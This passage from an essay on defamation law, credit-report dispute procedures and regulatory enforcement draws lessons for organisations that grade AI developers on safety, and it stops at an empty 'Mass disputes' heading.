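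Older libel law generally presumed that a damaging statement was false and left the publisher to prove it true. Maurice Hepps argued for this rule when he sued *The Philadelphia Inquirer* for linking him and his company to organised crime. As the Free Speech Center's *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* explains, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in 1986 that even a private plaintiff who sues a news organisation over a statement on a public matter must prove the statement false. Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority.

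The ruling determines who wins when nobody can establish the truth. Such cases are common in AI safety, because raters often make claims about testing or internal rules that outsiders cannot verify. A company that sues over such a claim has to show what it did, and the rater's lawyers can demand the relevant records, so some companies may prefer to accept a bad grade. However, the justices left open whether the rule also applies to defendants outside the news media, so an AI rater might first have to argue that it deserves the same treatment.

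By then many lawyers believed that opinions could not be defamatory. They relied on the statement in *Gertz* that under the First Amendment "there is no such thing as a false idea" (reproduced in Oxford University Press's *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, 2013). The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). An Ohio newspaper columnist had implied that Michael Milkovich, a high school wrestling coach, had lied under oath about an incident involving his team.

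Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the passage in *Gertz* did not create a blanket exemption for anything a writer calls opinion. Somebody who writes "In my opinion Jones is a liar" still implies facts about Jones. Stating the facts behind an opinion does not always protect the writer either, because those facts may be wrong or incomplete. A court could compare Milkovich's testimony with other evidence to determine whether he had lied, so the case could go ahead.

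The Court kept the protection for statements that nobody can prove false. It also kept the protection for what Annenberg Classroom's *Court Decides Opinion Not Always Protected* describes as loose, figurative or exaggerated language, which no reader would take as a serious factual accusation. Together these make up protected opinion, and a factual claim does not qualify just because the writer adds "in our view". The *Los Angeles Times* called the decision a "huge setback" for the press, which the encyclopedia entry *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* rightly considers a misunderstanding.

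### The test in order

If a company sues an American rater for defamation over one sentence that plainly refers to the company and damages its reputation, the decisions from 1964 to 1990 raise five questions.

1. Could evidence prove the sentence false? If it is a judgement that implies no false facts, or an obvious exaggeration, the company loses.
2. Does it deal with a matter of public concern? The safety of widely used AI systems almost certainly qualifies. A confidential report to a few lenders about one borrower's solvency usually does not.
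3. Is the company a public figure? A developer that testifies on AI laws and advertises its safety record probably is, at least in the debate about AI safety. A small firm that has stayed out of the debate probably is not. The rater cannot make it one merely by criticising it. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to treat a scientist as a public figure just because a senator had publicised his research as a waste of public money.
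4. What fault must the company show? A public figure has to prove actual malice. A private company suing over a matter of public concern has to prove at least negligence, and needs actual malice for presumed or punitive damages. On a private matter, it can get those damages without actual malice.
5. Who has to prove what? On a matter of public concern the company must prove that the sentence is false, at least against a news organisation. Where actual malice is required, the company must prove that too, with what the justices in *Sullivan* called "convincing clarity".

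### Three sentences about one company

Tarnwick AI, an invented developer, sells a widely used model and lobbies on AI laws, so it is probably a public figure. Of three sentences a rater might print about Tarnwick in its next report, "It has published no safety framework" carries the most legal risk. In this example, Tarnwick published a framework in March as an annex to its model's technical documentation, but the rater's researcher looked only at the company's policy pages. Tarnwick can prove the sentence false by linking to the annex. The sentence is also damaging because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so readers may conclude that Tarnwick broke the law.

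Tarnwick would probably still lose, since overlooking an annex is an honest mistake. If Tarnwick were a private company, a jury would have to decide whether a careful rater would have searched the documentation or asked. If Tarnwick had sent the annex during pre-publication review and the rater had printed the sentence anyway, Tarnwick would have strong evidence of actual malice. The rater could have avoided most of this risk by writing that it had found no framework on the company's policy pages as of a given date. That would have been true and shown readers where to look next.

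"Its framework is weak" is an opinion, because there is no agreed measure of strength that a court could apply. But the rater's reasons for that opinion can include false statements of fact. If the rater adds that the framework names no level of risk at which Tarnwick would stop a release, and page 9 names one, Tarnwick can sue over that false statement, even though "weak" is still an opinion.

The statement "It earns an F" is normally protected in the same way, especially when a panel of experts weighs the evidence as it sees fit. A grade calculated by a published formula is easier to challenge. If an F means that a company met fewer than 10 of 37 indicators, and the rater's own scores show that Tarnwick met 14, the F misstates the result. A rater that says seven experts chose the grade is also making a factual claim about its own procedure.

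If the rater publishes an F without explanation, readers may also suppose that it knows something it has not revealed, such as a concealed accident, and Tarnwick can argue that the grade implies this. If the rater prints the passages it relied on, the criterion and its reasoning, readers can see that the F is a conclusion from those passages and can reach a different one. Tarnwick then has to find a false statement in the evidence, or an omission that makes the evidence misleading. SaferAI's practice of publishing the relevant passages with each score therefore protects its grades well, but it also produces hundreds of checkable statements, and SaferAI has to correct those that turn out to be wrong.

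The actual malice rule protects an honest rater that gives detailed reasons and gets one of them wrong, at least when it rates large developers. Such a rater has less need to guard against lawsuits by publishing adjectives without reasons. Leaving out the reasons would give it fewer factual claims to defend, but companies could not point to specific errors, and readers could not judge whether the grade was fair. Bond-rating agencies later used the opinion defence for grades that investors relied on far more heavily. Under any of these rules, a rater that is sued must still pay to defend itself. Anti-SLAPP laws try to reduce that cost by allowing judges to dismiss some suits early.

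### How Germany protects product tests

German courts first look at how the rater worked. In December 1975 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on a ski-binding manufacturer's complaint against Stiftung Warentest, a consumer-testing foundation that the German government had set up. The court gave product testers wide latitude in choosing their methods and presenting their results, provided that the tests were neutral, competent and objective, and that the methods and conclusions were defensible. A test was objective if the testers had made a genuine effort to be accurate, even if the result later proved wrong.

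The German approach gives a rater standards to work towards before anyone sues. An AI rater could demonstrate neutrality by disclosing its funding and its work for rated companies, competence by using qualified graders, and objectivity by applying the same criteria to everyone. American judges would treat most of these steps only as indirect evidence of what the rater believed or how careful it was. The latitude given to raters matters under the German approach because judges may otherwise second-guess their methods.

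German law is also stricter about false facts. In late 2013 Stiftung Warentest gave Ritter Sport's hazelnut chocolate its lowest grade, "deficient", because of the label rather than the taste. The label promised natural flavouring, but the foundation told readers that piperonal, an aroma substance in the chocolate, was chemically produced. Ritter Sport denied this, citing an assurance from its supplier, and obtained an injunction within weeks.

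The Higher Regional Court in Munich upheld the injunction in September 2014. The foundation's laboratory had detected piperonal but had not established how it was made. The foundation had inferred that it was artificial, but readers would have understood that tests had proved this. Because the grade was based on this claim, the latitude for value judgements did not protect the grade.

A German court can forbid the repetition of a false factual claim without finding fault, so Ritter Sport did not have to show that the foundation had been reckless or even negligent. Germany's state press laws also entitle people to a printed reply to factual claims about them in newspapers and magazines, which the US Supreme Court had ruled out in *Tornillo*. German law thus offers a remedy for the honest mistake that worried Justice White. An injunction can cost the rater less than an American damages award,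 but it is faster and easier to obtain, so a company could use one to delay a true finding that the rater cannot yet prove.

An AI rater would repeat Stiftung Warentest's mistake if it found no published test results from a company and wrote that the company had not tested its model. A company with unpublished results could prove that statement false.

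## From 1970: the duty to investigate and correct credit reports

American libel law let some victims of false reports collect damages, but it did not require anyone to correct the reports. Congress created that duty for credit bureaus in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Bureaus must show people their files and investigate any entries they dispute. In exchange, the Act protects bureaus from most defamation suits.

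### The exchange

An immunity clause in the U.S. Code's *Conditions and form of disclosure to consumers* (2024) prevents consumers from suing for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information they obtained through the Act's disclosure rules. It protects bureaus, businesses that use their reports, and furnishers (the lenders and other businesses that supply the information). It does not cover false information supplied "with malice or willful intent to injure such consumer".

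Because immunity is tied to disclosure, a modern bureau can show a consumer their file without inviting an ordinary libel suit over an honest mistake. The Mercantile Agency's old reason for hiding its entries from merchants therefore no longer applies.

Qualified privilege had also protected honest mistakes, but it gave the injured merchant nothing in return. Under the Act, a consumer can sue a bureau that neglects the required procedures. Liability therefore depends mainly on how the bureau handled the information. A bureau that took reasonable care may owe no damages for a false report, but it must still correct the entry once the consumer disputes it.

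### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose a bureau's file shows that Ana Reyes, an invented borrower, is three months behind on a credit card she never opened. The bureau already had a duty under section 1681e(b) of the Act to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". This is a duty of care, so the false entry alone does not prove that the bureau broke the law.

Reyes begins by asking for her file. Once she proves her identity, the bureau must disclose the contents in writing, unless she chooses another form. It must also provide trained staff to explain them, and she can bring someone with her. The bureau must also tell her who has recently received a report about her.

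Reyes then disputes the entry, and her letter reaches the bureau on Monday 1 June. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the bureau has 30 days, until 30 June, to carry out a reasonable reinvestigation free of charge. If she sends more relevant information during June, the bureau can take up to 15 extra days, unless it has already found the entry wrong or unverifiable. The original Act required only an investigation "within a reasonable period of time", and Congress added the deadline in 1996.

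The bureau has five business days, until Friday 5 June, to notify the card issuer and forward all the relevant information Reyes has sent. Under section 1681s-2(b), the issuer must then investigate, review that information and report back. If the entry is wrong, the issuer must also tell the other nationwide bureaus to which it sent the entry. The issuer's duties begin only when a bureau forwards the dispute, so if Reyes complains only to the issuer, she cannot sue it under this section for ignoring her.

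The bureau can end the investigation early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, for example because Reyes has given it too little information to investigate. It then has five business days to tell her why and what else it needs. An AI rater could use the same rule for vague objections.

If the entry turns out to be wrong or incomplete, or the bureau cannot verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it and tell the issuer. It must send Reyes the result and a revised report within five business days of finishing its investigation. She can ask how the bureau checked the entry and whom it contacted, and the bureau has 15 days to answer. A bureau that deletes the entry within three business days of receiving the dispute can skip several of these steps. This makes deleting an entry cheaper than investigating it, even when the entry is true.

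Deleted entries can come back when a lender sends its next batch of data, so the bureau must maintain procedures to keep them out. It can restore an entry only if the furnisher certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it must tell Reyes within five business days of restoring it.

If the investigation does not resolve the dispute, Reyes can add a statement to her file. The bureau can limit it to 100 words if it helps her write a clear summary. Any later report containing the entry must note that she disputes it and include her statement or an accurate summary, unless the bureau has reasonable grounds to consider the statement frivolous. This gives her a legal right of reply, which the Supreme Court did not allow Florida to impose on newspapers. A report to a lender about one person's debts has a weaker claim to constitutional protection than an editorial about a candidate.

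Reyes can also have the bureau notify earlier recipients of the deletion or send them her statement. She can name anyone who received the disputed information in the previous six months, or two years if the report was for employment. A public AI rater does not know all its readers, but it can post a correction beside the grade and send it to other raters and to the news outlets that reported the grade. The Act requires nationwide bureaus to run an automated system through which furnishers can pass corrections to all of them. AI raters that share evidence, as the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI do, also need a way to pass corrections to each other.

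### When asking the source again is not enough

Jennifer Cushman, a university student in Vermont, went through this procedure in 1994. Someone, possibly a member of her household in Philadelphia, had obtained three credit cards in her name and run up about $2,400 in debt. She learned of the debt from a bill collector and told Trans Union, a credit bureau, that the cards were not hers.

A Trans Union clerk telephoned American Express and Chase to ask whether their records matched Cushman's name, address and social security number. They did, because the impostor had used her details. The clerk also learned that Cushman had not opened a fraud investigation with either company, so the entries stayed. Trans Union could not reach Citibank and deleted the Citibank entry, but restored it months later after Citibank confirmed it. When Cushman wrote again and offered sworn statements, Trans Union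 repeated the same check. She eventually went to the card companies herself. A Citibank employee compared her handwriting with that on the application and concluded that the application was fraudulent, and the other two companies reached similar conclusions.

Trans Union argued that it only had to confirm an entry with the source. In *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp*, Judge Cowen (1997) rejected this argument on behalf of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, writing that a reinvestigation must be more than "merely parroting information received from other sources". If a bureau could meet the duty to reinvestigate by repeating its original check, that duty would add almost nothing to the duty of accuracy. Checking behind the source of every entry would be expensive, but after a complaint the bureau needs to look into only the disputed entry.

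Cowen drew on *Henson v. CSC Credit Services* (1994), in which a court docket wrongly recorded a judgment against a man and two credit bureaus copied the error. The appeals court held that bureaus could rely on the docket at first, but perhaps not after he disputed the entry.

Whether a bureau has to go beyond its source depends on several factors, including whether it knows or should know that the source may be unreliable, and how the cost of checking compares with the harm an error could cause. Trans Union paid its clerks $7.50 an hour and expected ten investigations an hour, so each one cost 75 cents in wages. Cowen thought a jury could find this too little. He sent the case back because the trial judge had taken that decision away from the jury, but he did not rule that Trans Union had broken the Act.

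Trans Union, like Lewis Tappan in the Beardsley dispute, had simply asked the same informant again. An AI rater would repeat their mistake if it answered a company's objection by asking the original scorer to reread the same documents. The cost of investigating would be a poor excuse, because even if all nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* disputed all 37 indicators, there would be 333 disputes, a number Trans Union expected one clerk to handle in less than a week.

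Trans Union also argued that a consumer's only remedy for an unresolved dispute was to add a statement to the file. Cowen rejected this too, because the Act provides for a statement only after a reasonable investigation has failed to settle the dispute. AI raters should likewise investigate a company's objection before resorting to publishing it alongside the claim. Printing a denial beside a false claim leaves readers to work out who is right, when the rater could often have found out.

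Cushman had also sued for defamation. To overcome the immunity, she needed evidence of malice or wilful intent to injure her. Both sides assumed that this standard was the same as the one for a wilful breach of the Act, and Cowen accepted the assumption without deciding whether it was correct. In 1980, another appeals court had held that the immunity clause required stronger proof.

### Which disputes can an investigation settle?

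Some disputes concern what a contract or a law means, and an investigator may be unable to resolve them. In *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit refused to give furnishers a blanket exemption from investigating legal disputes. It asked whether a furnisher could objectively and readily verify the information the consumer was relying on. Appeals courts in New York and Atlanta had already taken a similar approach.

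By that test, an AI rater can settle by investigation whether a safety framework exists, but not whether it is weak. In a dispute over a criterion, such as the one about BLOOM-Z's licence, an investigation can establish only the facts that the rater judges by that criterion.

Congress has left the bureaus no discretion in some disputes. Under a 2018 amendment, a bureau must delete a veteran's medical debt from a credit report when it receives proof that the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable for the debt. An AI rater could likewise announce in advance which documents, such as a dated framework on the company's website, will settle a disputed point.

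In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, adopted a rule to remove medical bills from the credit reports that lenders use. A federal judge in Texas struck it down in July, ruling that it went beyond the Act. The rule would have left the ordinary dispute procedure in place.

### Damages and the right to sue

A consumer who proves that a bureau negligently broke the Act can recover actual losses and legal costs. If the breach was wilful, the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* also allows the consumer to claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, plus punitive damages. These sums are small for one person but can become very large when thousands sue together, so the definition of "wilful" matters a great deal.

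In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that wilful violations of the Act include reckless ones as well as intentional ones. The case concerned insurers that had not told new customers that their credit reports had affected the price. Safeco had misread the Act, but the Court found that this was not reckless, because the wording was unclear and neither the appeals courts nor the responsible agency had clearly warned against its reading. After the ruling, consumers did not have to prove intent to win the larger awards for wilful violations, but they could not win them from companies whose reading of the Act was mistaken but reasonable.

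In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court next limited who could sue. Thomas Robins complained that Spokeo, a website that compiles profiles of people, had wrongly described him as married, wealthy and employed, with children and a graduate degree. The Court held that consumers can sue in federal court over a violation of the Act only if it caused them a concrete injury, which a wrong postcode, for example, would rarely do. It sent the case back to the appeals court to reconsider whether Robins had suffered such an injury.

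*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) showed how many people this rule could exclude. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. According to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the dealer's credit check from TransUnion showed that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife had to buy it. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. When Ramirez asked for his file, the first letter left out the match. A second letter mentioned it but omitted the required summary of his rights.

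Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which the appeals court reduced to about $40 million. During the seven months in question, TransUnion had sent businesses reports containing the misleading alerts about only 1,853 of these people. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that only those 1,853 could sue over TransUnion's careless procedures, because their injury resembled defamation. The majority wrote that "a letter that is not sent does not harm anyone", as quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, and nobody outside the company had seen the same alert in the other 6,332 people's files.

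Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the three liberal justices, thought that even these people had suffered harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. Thomas's view fits the purpose of the Act better, since the duty of accuracy is supposed to catch an error before a lender reads it. Under the majority's rule, a consumer who finds a dangerous error in time will find it harder to enforce that duty than one who has already lost a loan. The privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove note in *Standing and Privacy Harms* that state courts are not under the same restriction, although federal rules tend to influence them.

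The majority's distinction affects the deadlines an AI rater should set. A slow, thorough review does the company little harm while a draft is private, but after publication, readers can see a false finding for as long as the investigation lasts. A rater should therefore set a shorter deadline for objections to a published grade, or mark the finding as disputed while it investigates.

### Dun & Bradstreet and disputes by businesses

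The Act defines a consumer as an individual, so an AI company has no rights under it, even if its grade is wrong. The rater does not get the Act's immunity either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2022), acknowledged in a letter about Dun & Bradstreet that even small businesses may lack the Act's protection when a commercial credit report is wrong.

The letter concerned a case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, brought under its general power to stop unfair and deceptive practices. Dun & Bradstreet maintained files on more than 300 million businesses and other organisations. The FTC's *Complaint* alleged that the company did not tell a business which supplier had reported a late payment, or the date and exact amount. When a business disputed such an entry, Dun & Bradstreet asked the supplier to recheck it but passed on no new information.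 If the supplier did not reply, the entry disappeared, but it returned if the supplier's next file contained it.

Dun & Bradstreet also made money from the complaints. According to the FTC, its salespeople routinely told dissatisfied businesses that they could improve their reports by buying CreditBuilder, a service with list prices from $899 to $1,999 a year. Subscribers could nominate suppliers to confirm that they paid their bills. Dun & Bradstreet rejected more than half of the nominations, and thousands of subscribers had none accepted. The CFPB saw a troubling conflict of interest in selling both the reports and services related to them. An AI rater that sold advice on raising its own grades would have the same conflict.

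Dun & Bradstreet settled, and in April 2022 the FTC finalised an order that gave businesses a free way to dispute their reports. The law firm Hudson Cook noted that the process mirrored parts of the Fair Credit Reporting Act but had shorter deadlines. The table compares the Act with the order's current version, the FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2026.

| | Individuals under the Act | Businesses under the order |
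|---|---|---|
| Time to investigate | 30 days, with up to 15 more | 7 business days for basic details such as an address, 14 for public records and payment history. Each period can double. |
| Entry that cannot be verified | Bureau deletes or modifies it | Dun & Bradstreet corrects or deletes it if it concerns payment history |
| Identity of the source | Consumer can ask whom the bureau contacted | Available for payment history only if the source permits it |
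| Statement of dispute | Up to 100 words or more, included or summarised in later reports | No such right |
| Notice to earlier recipients | Six months back, or two years for employment | 60 days back, for deleted payment history |
| Who can sue over a breach | The consumer, if injured | The government |

The order requires Dun & Bradstreet to notify recipients whom the business identifies, but not to reveal who the recipients are. Greenmoss Builders would therefore still not have received everything it asked for in 1976.

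Businesses can see and dispute the facts in their files, but the order lets Dun & Bradstreet keep its scores, ratings and calculations private. That is sensible where it protects judgement, but it can also hide mistakes in the calculations. A business that finds its payment history correct cannot tell whether Dun & Bradstreet applied its formula properly. SaferAI publishes its criteria and reasoning, so a company can find that kind of error.

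In September 2025 the government sued Dun & Bradstreet for breaking the 2022 order. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Modifying Order* (2026) lists the alleged violations as misrepresentations, subscription renewals at prices other than list prices, and missing records. None concerned how the company handled disputes. The FTC had announced a settlement of $5.7 million, but the court's order in January 2026 required a penalty of $2.06 million and refunds of $2.79 million (Basch, 2026, *Dun & Bradstreet ordered to pay $4.8 million to settle FTC complaint*).

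The revised order also requires Dun & Bradstreet to notify the FTC if it misses the deadlines for updating its records in more than 10% of requested reinvestigations in any month. The FTC would therefore learn of frequent delays, but a company could meet every deadline and still decide disputes badly.

The order binds only Dun & Bradstreet, and the FTC's power over unfair practices generally covers only for-profit businesses. A nonprofit AI rater that adopted such a procedure would therefore be doing so voluntarily.

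### Findings that nobody can verify

An AI rater should not copy the Act's rule on unverifiable entries. The rule works tolerably for debts because the lender has the account records and can usually confirm a real debt easily. A true entry may disappear if the lender fails to confirm it, but the lender could have prevented that.

In AI safety, the company under criticism usually has the records. Suppose a former employee tells a rater that a developer skipped a safety test it had promised to run. The developer denies it, and the employee, afraid of being sued, stops answering messages. If the rater deleted every disputed finding it could no longer verify, the developer could clear itself by denying the claim and keeping its test records private. Deleting such findings would weaken developers' incentive to keep their promises, as indiscriminate appeals do.

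The rater could instead ask for the test record. A developer that ran the test can normally produce the record, so the request is more likely to clear an innocent company than a guilty one. If the record contains trade secrets or dangerous details, the rater can inspect it privately or accept confirmation from an independent expert. If the developer produces nothing, the rater has to decide whether its other evidence justifies the claim. It may have to replace "skipped the test" with the narrower statement that the developer has not shown that it ran the test.

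## 2003 to 2026: how often credit-report disputes correct errors

For four decades after Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, nobody had reliable national figures on how often credit reports contained errors or how often disputes corrected them. In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to find out. The FTC ran two pilot studies and delivered its main results in December 2012.

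### 1,001 people and their credit reports

In the pilots, people with low credit scores were more likely to have errors in their reports but less likely to take part, so results from volunteers were misleading. For the main study, the three nationwide bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) supplied a list of 174,680 randomly selected people. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), the researchers sent proportionally more invitations to people with below-average scores and offered them $75 instead of $25. They adjusted successive waves of invitations until the participants resembled the whole list in score, age, sex and region. Response rates were still low, at 2.2% in the lowest band of scores and 6.7% in one of the highest, so people who already suspected an error may have been overrepresented.

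Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the 1,001 participants had examined 2,968 credit reports. Each participant reviewed their reports by telephone with a trained researcher, looking for errors in the information used to calculate credit scores. When they found one, the researcher drafted a dispute letter, which the participant signed and posted to the bureau. The letter did not reveal that it came from a study. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained the disputed reports again, and FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores, recalculated the scores.

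| | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a possible material error | 262 | 26% |
| Obtained at least one change | 206 | 21% |
| Credit score changed | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

Scores rose for 120 people and fell for nine. More than half of the changes were smaller than 20 points, but even a small change can affect the interest rate lenders offer if it moves someone into another risk tier.

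The bureaus' trade association welcomed the study in a press release, PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*. Slides shown to the Utah Legislature described 97.8% of reports as "materially accurate", because only 2.2% had an error that raised the price of credit. This is compatible with the FTC's 5%, which counts people rather than reports, because a serious error may appear in only one of a person's three reports. Counting people is better for judging the harm, since lenders often combine all three reports.

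The same choice can make an AI rater look more accurate. If it gets 97% of its findings right and scores each company on 37 indicators, it will publish about one error per company on average.

### The disputes that failed

The success rate also depends on whether it is counted by person or by item. Of the people who disputed something, 79% got at least one change and 37% got every change they asked for. The bureaus changed 55% of the disputed items with known outcomes (864 of 1,561).

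About a year later, the researchers tried to interview 179 people who still had at least one unchanged item, and reached 121. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, and 84 still believed that something in their report was wrong. The researchers could not reach the other 58, so the share of all 179 who accepted the bureau's decision could be from 21% to 53%.

Half of the 84 had decided not to pursue the matter, most often because the error seemed unimportant or they had no time. An AI rater should therefore not assume that a company that stops objecting has accepted the finding. Some participants may also have given up without knowing the outcome. Of the 121, 49 said the bureau had never told them it was leaving the item unchanged. About half of the 56 who remembered a notice said it gave no reason. Participants may have misremembered, and the researchers had not seen the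 notices.

Consumers were sometimes wrong about their own accounts. The researchers reached 51 of the 78 people who had said a credit account was not theirs, and 14 of them now recognised it or thought it might be theirs. If a bureau had deleted such an account, the original study would have counted the deletion as a confirmed error.

The study's main weakness is that the FTC treated an entry as wrong if the bureau changed it after a dispute, so it measured errors with the same procedure whose reliability was in question. No neutral investigator examined the underlying debts. Counting every complaint as valid would raise the share of people with a material error from 21% to 26%, but would still leave out errors that participants missed. It would also leave out many errors in the consumer's favour, such as a missed payment that never reached the report, because people have little reason to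 dispute these.

Companies rated on AI safety have the same bias, since they will point out false alarms but rarely breaches that the rater overlooked. A rater that checks only disputed findings will therefore mostly correct errors that made companies look worse. It can reduce this imbalance by having a second person recheck a random sample of undisputed findings, including favourable ones.

### What reaches the lender

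The bureaus handle most disputes through e-OSCAR, an electronic network that links them to the lenders, collectors and other furnishers of their data. The CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) describes how it worked at the time. Consumers contacted the bureaus about 8 million times in 2011, disputing 32 to 38 million items. For each disputed account, the consumer or a bureau employee chose one or two of 29 codes, such as "Not his/hers" or "Consumer states inaccurate information". The bureaus forwarded about 85% of these disputes to the furnisher and settled the rest themselves.

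The form had room for 255 characters of explanation, but only 26% of disputes included any. The bureaus generally did not pass on documents, although the Act required them to forward all relevant information. If a consumer sent a letter from the bank confirming that a debt was paid, the employee investigating the dispute might see only a code. That employee typically looked up the account in the furnisher's electronic records and told the bureau to keep, change or delete the entry.

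Whether this works depends on where the error came from. Suppose Ana Reyes, the invented borrower, disputes a credit card she never opened, and her dispute goes through e-OSCAR. If the bureau garbled the card issuer's data, the issuer's records will differ from the report, and comparing them will probably reveal the error. If the bureau put another Ana Reyes's debt in her file, the issuer is likely to find a genuine debt under that name and confirm it. The CFPB warned that furnishers were likely to confirm such mismatched accounts. If an impostor opened the card, the issuer will probably confirm it too, as happened in Jennifer Cushman's case.

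Rechecking the source therefore mainly corrects errors made after the source created its record. A rater that took a finding from a news article can reread the article to see whether it copied the claim correctly. To learn whether the article was right, the rater needs evidence independent of the article, such as a test record or a second witness.

### What a changed entry proves

The trade association gave the CFPB the results of disputes over a 120-day period. Furnishers confirmed 22% of the disputed entries, changed 61% and deleted about 13%. The bureaus changed or deleted another 4% because the furnisher had not replied in time.

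Nearly 80% of the disputed entries were changed, up from 27% in 2002, but the changed entries were not necessarily wrong. Many large lenders respond to a dispute by automatically sending the latest account details, such as a new balance, whether or not the old ones were mistaken. The figures do not separate the increase due to better investigations from the increase due to these automatic updates.

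The share of disputes that lead to a change is a poor measure of how well a credit bureau corrects errors. Suppose two bureaus each receive 100 disputes, 60 of them about real errors. The first corrects 54 of the errors and wrongly changes 6 true entries. The second deletes 60% of disputed entries whether or not they are true, which removes 36 errors and 24 true entries. Both bureaus change 60 entries, but only the first is much more likely to change a false entry than a true one. An appeals process needs that selectivity to strengthen the incentive to behave well.

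An AI rater could mislead readers in the same way without meaning to. If a company publishes a safety framework after seeing a draft rating and the rater raises the company's score, the rater has updated a finding that was true when it was written. Its correction log should have separate categories for such updates, for the rater's own mistakes, and for findings it withdrew because it could no longer support them. Otherwise a rater whose reviews prompted many companies to improve would look careless.

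### Equifax and Experian

By the end of 2013 the trade association had changed e-OSCAR so that furnishers received consumers' documents, and consumers could upload them online. The CFPB later found that this had not solved the problem. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (January 2025) against Equifax covers practices going back to October 2017. Equifax was handling about 765,000 disputes a month. It agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

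According to the CFPB, Equifax's employees did not review most of the documents that consumers submitted online, although company policy required them to. When Equifax did consider documents, it could reject a credible one for showing only part of an account number. It did not publish its criteria or tell consumers why it had rejected a document. Furnishers received the documents but could reply only with a two-digit code. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted that reply without review, even when the consumer's evidence contradicted it. The court in *Cushman* had rejected such reliance on furnishers in 1997.

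Equifax also relied on a single contractor to check disputed bankruptcies. Even when a consumer sent documents that contradicted the contractor, Equifax's policies did not call for employees to check the federal courts' online records, a cheap and independent source.

Some letters reporting the results told the consumer both that the bureau had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted the item. They did not show the entry before and after the change, which an AI rater could easily include in a correction log. About 250,000 people received letters saying that an investigation was still in progress when it had already finished.

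In its follow-up, the FTC found that deleted entries came back for only two of 202 people within about a year, though one of them lost the 31 points gained from the deletion. In its order, the CFPB found that Equifax's safeguards could miss a deleted debt if a new collector bought and reported it. The two findings may be compatible, because the CFPB gave no overall rate and returning entries may still have been rare. The FTC's two cases are also too few to show how often this happened to people whose debts were sold.

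The order required Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty, or about $1.60 for each dispute the company handles in a year, according to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. It also covered a coding error that had sent lenders inaccurate credit scores. Equifax later agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims over that error, and about 4 million people may be eligible, according to Ayers (2026), *Equifax Agrees to $100 Million Settlement Over Credit Score Error*. People disputing their own files could hardly have found a fault in the scoring software, so a rater that calculates its grades needs to test the calculation itself.

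Ten days before the Equifax order, the CFPB had sued Experian over similar practices. Experian called the suit an attempt to "legislate through enforcement", according to the legal news service Law360. The CFPB's new leadership asked for a pause in March 2025, but the judge refused. In August she dismissed the complaint with permission to amend it, because the agreement extending the CFPB's time to sue named a different Experian company. The CFPB amended the complaint, and in October she let the case go ahead. In January 2026 she struck out Experian's defence that the CFPB had waited too long to sue, but left four other defences the CFPB had challenged, according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026). In mid-2026 the CFPB's page on the case, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, still listed the exchange of evidence as ongoing, and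 no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

### More complaints and less relief

People unhappy with a credit bureau can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards most complaints to the company. The CFPB received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, nearly 3.2 million in 2024 and more than 6.6 million in 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting (Orrick, *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025*, 2026).

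Meanwhile two of the three bureaus granted relief less often. Relief is usually a change to the consumer's report, but can be money. The news organisation ProPublica found that Experian provided relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate was fairly steady for several years, but began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October.

These declines coincided with deep cuts at the CFPB. Russell Vought, a White House official, became acting director in February 2025 and ordered the agency to stop nearly all its work. According to ProPublica's report, reposted in beSpacific's *Credit Bureaus Are Leaving More Mistakes on Frustrated Consumers’ Reports*, the agency then tried to fire most of its staff, froze investigations and dropped an enforcement action against TransUnion. The law firm Goodwin counted six credit-reporting matters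 that the CFPB dismissed that year. A lawsuit has blocked some of the cuts, but the agency's latest plan would leave its complaints team 40% smaller than in early 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, a plaintiff in that lawsuit, told ProPublica that only "a lawsuit or a regulator" makes the bureaus act (quoted in NCLC, 2026). The timing supports Wu's view but does not prove it. Private suits do not seem to have made up for the missing regulator so far. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that federal consumer-protection cases reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting, yet relief at Experian collapsed that year.

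### Mass disputes

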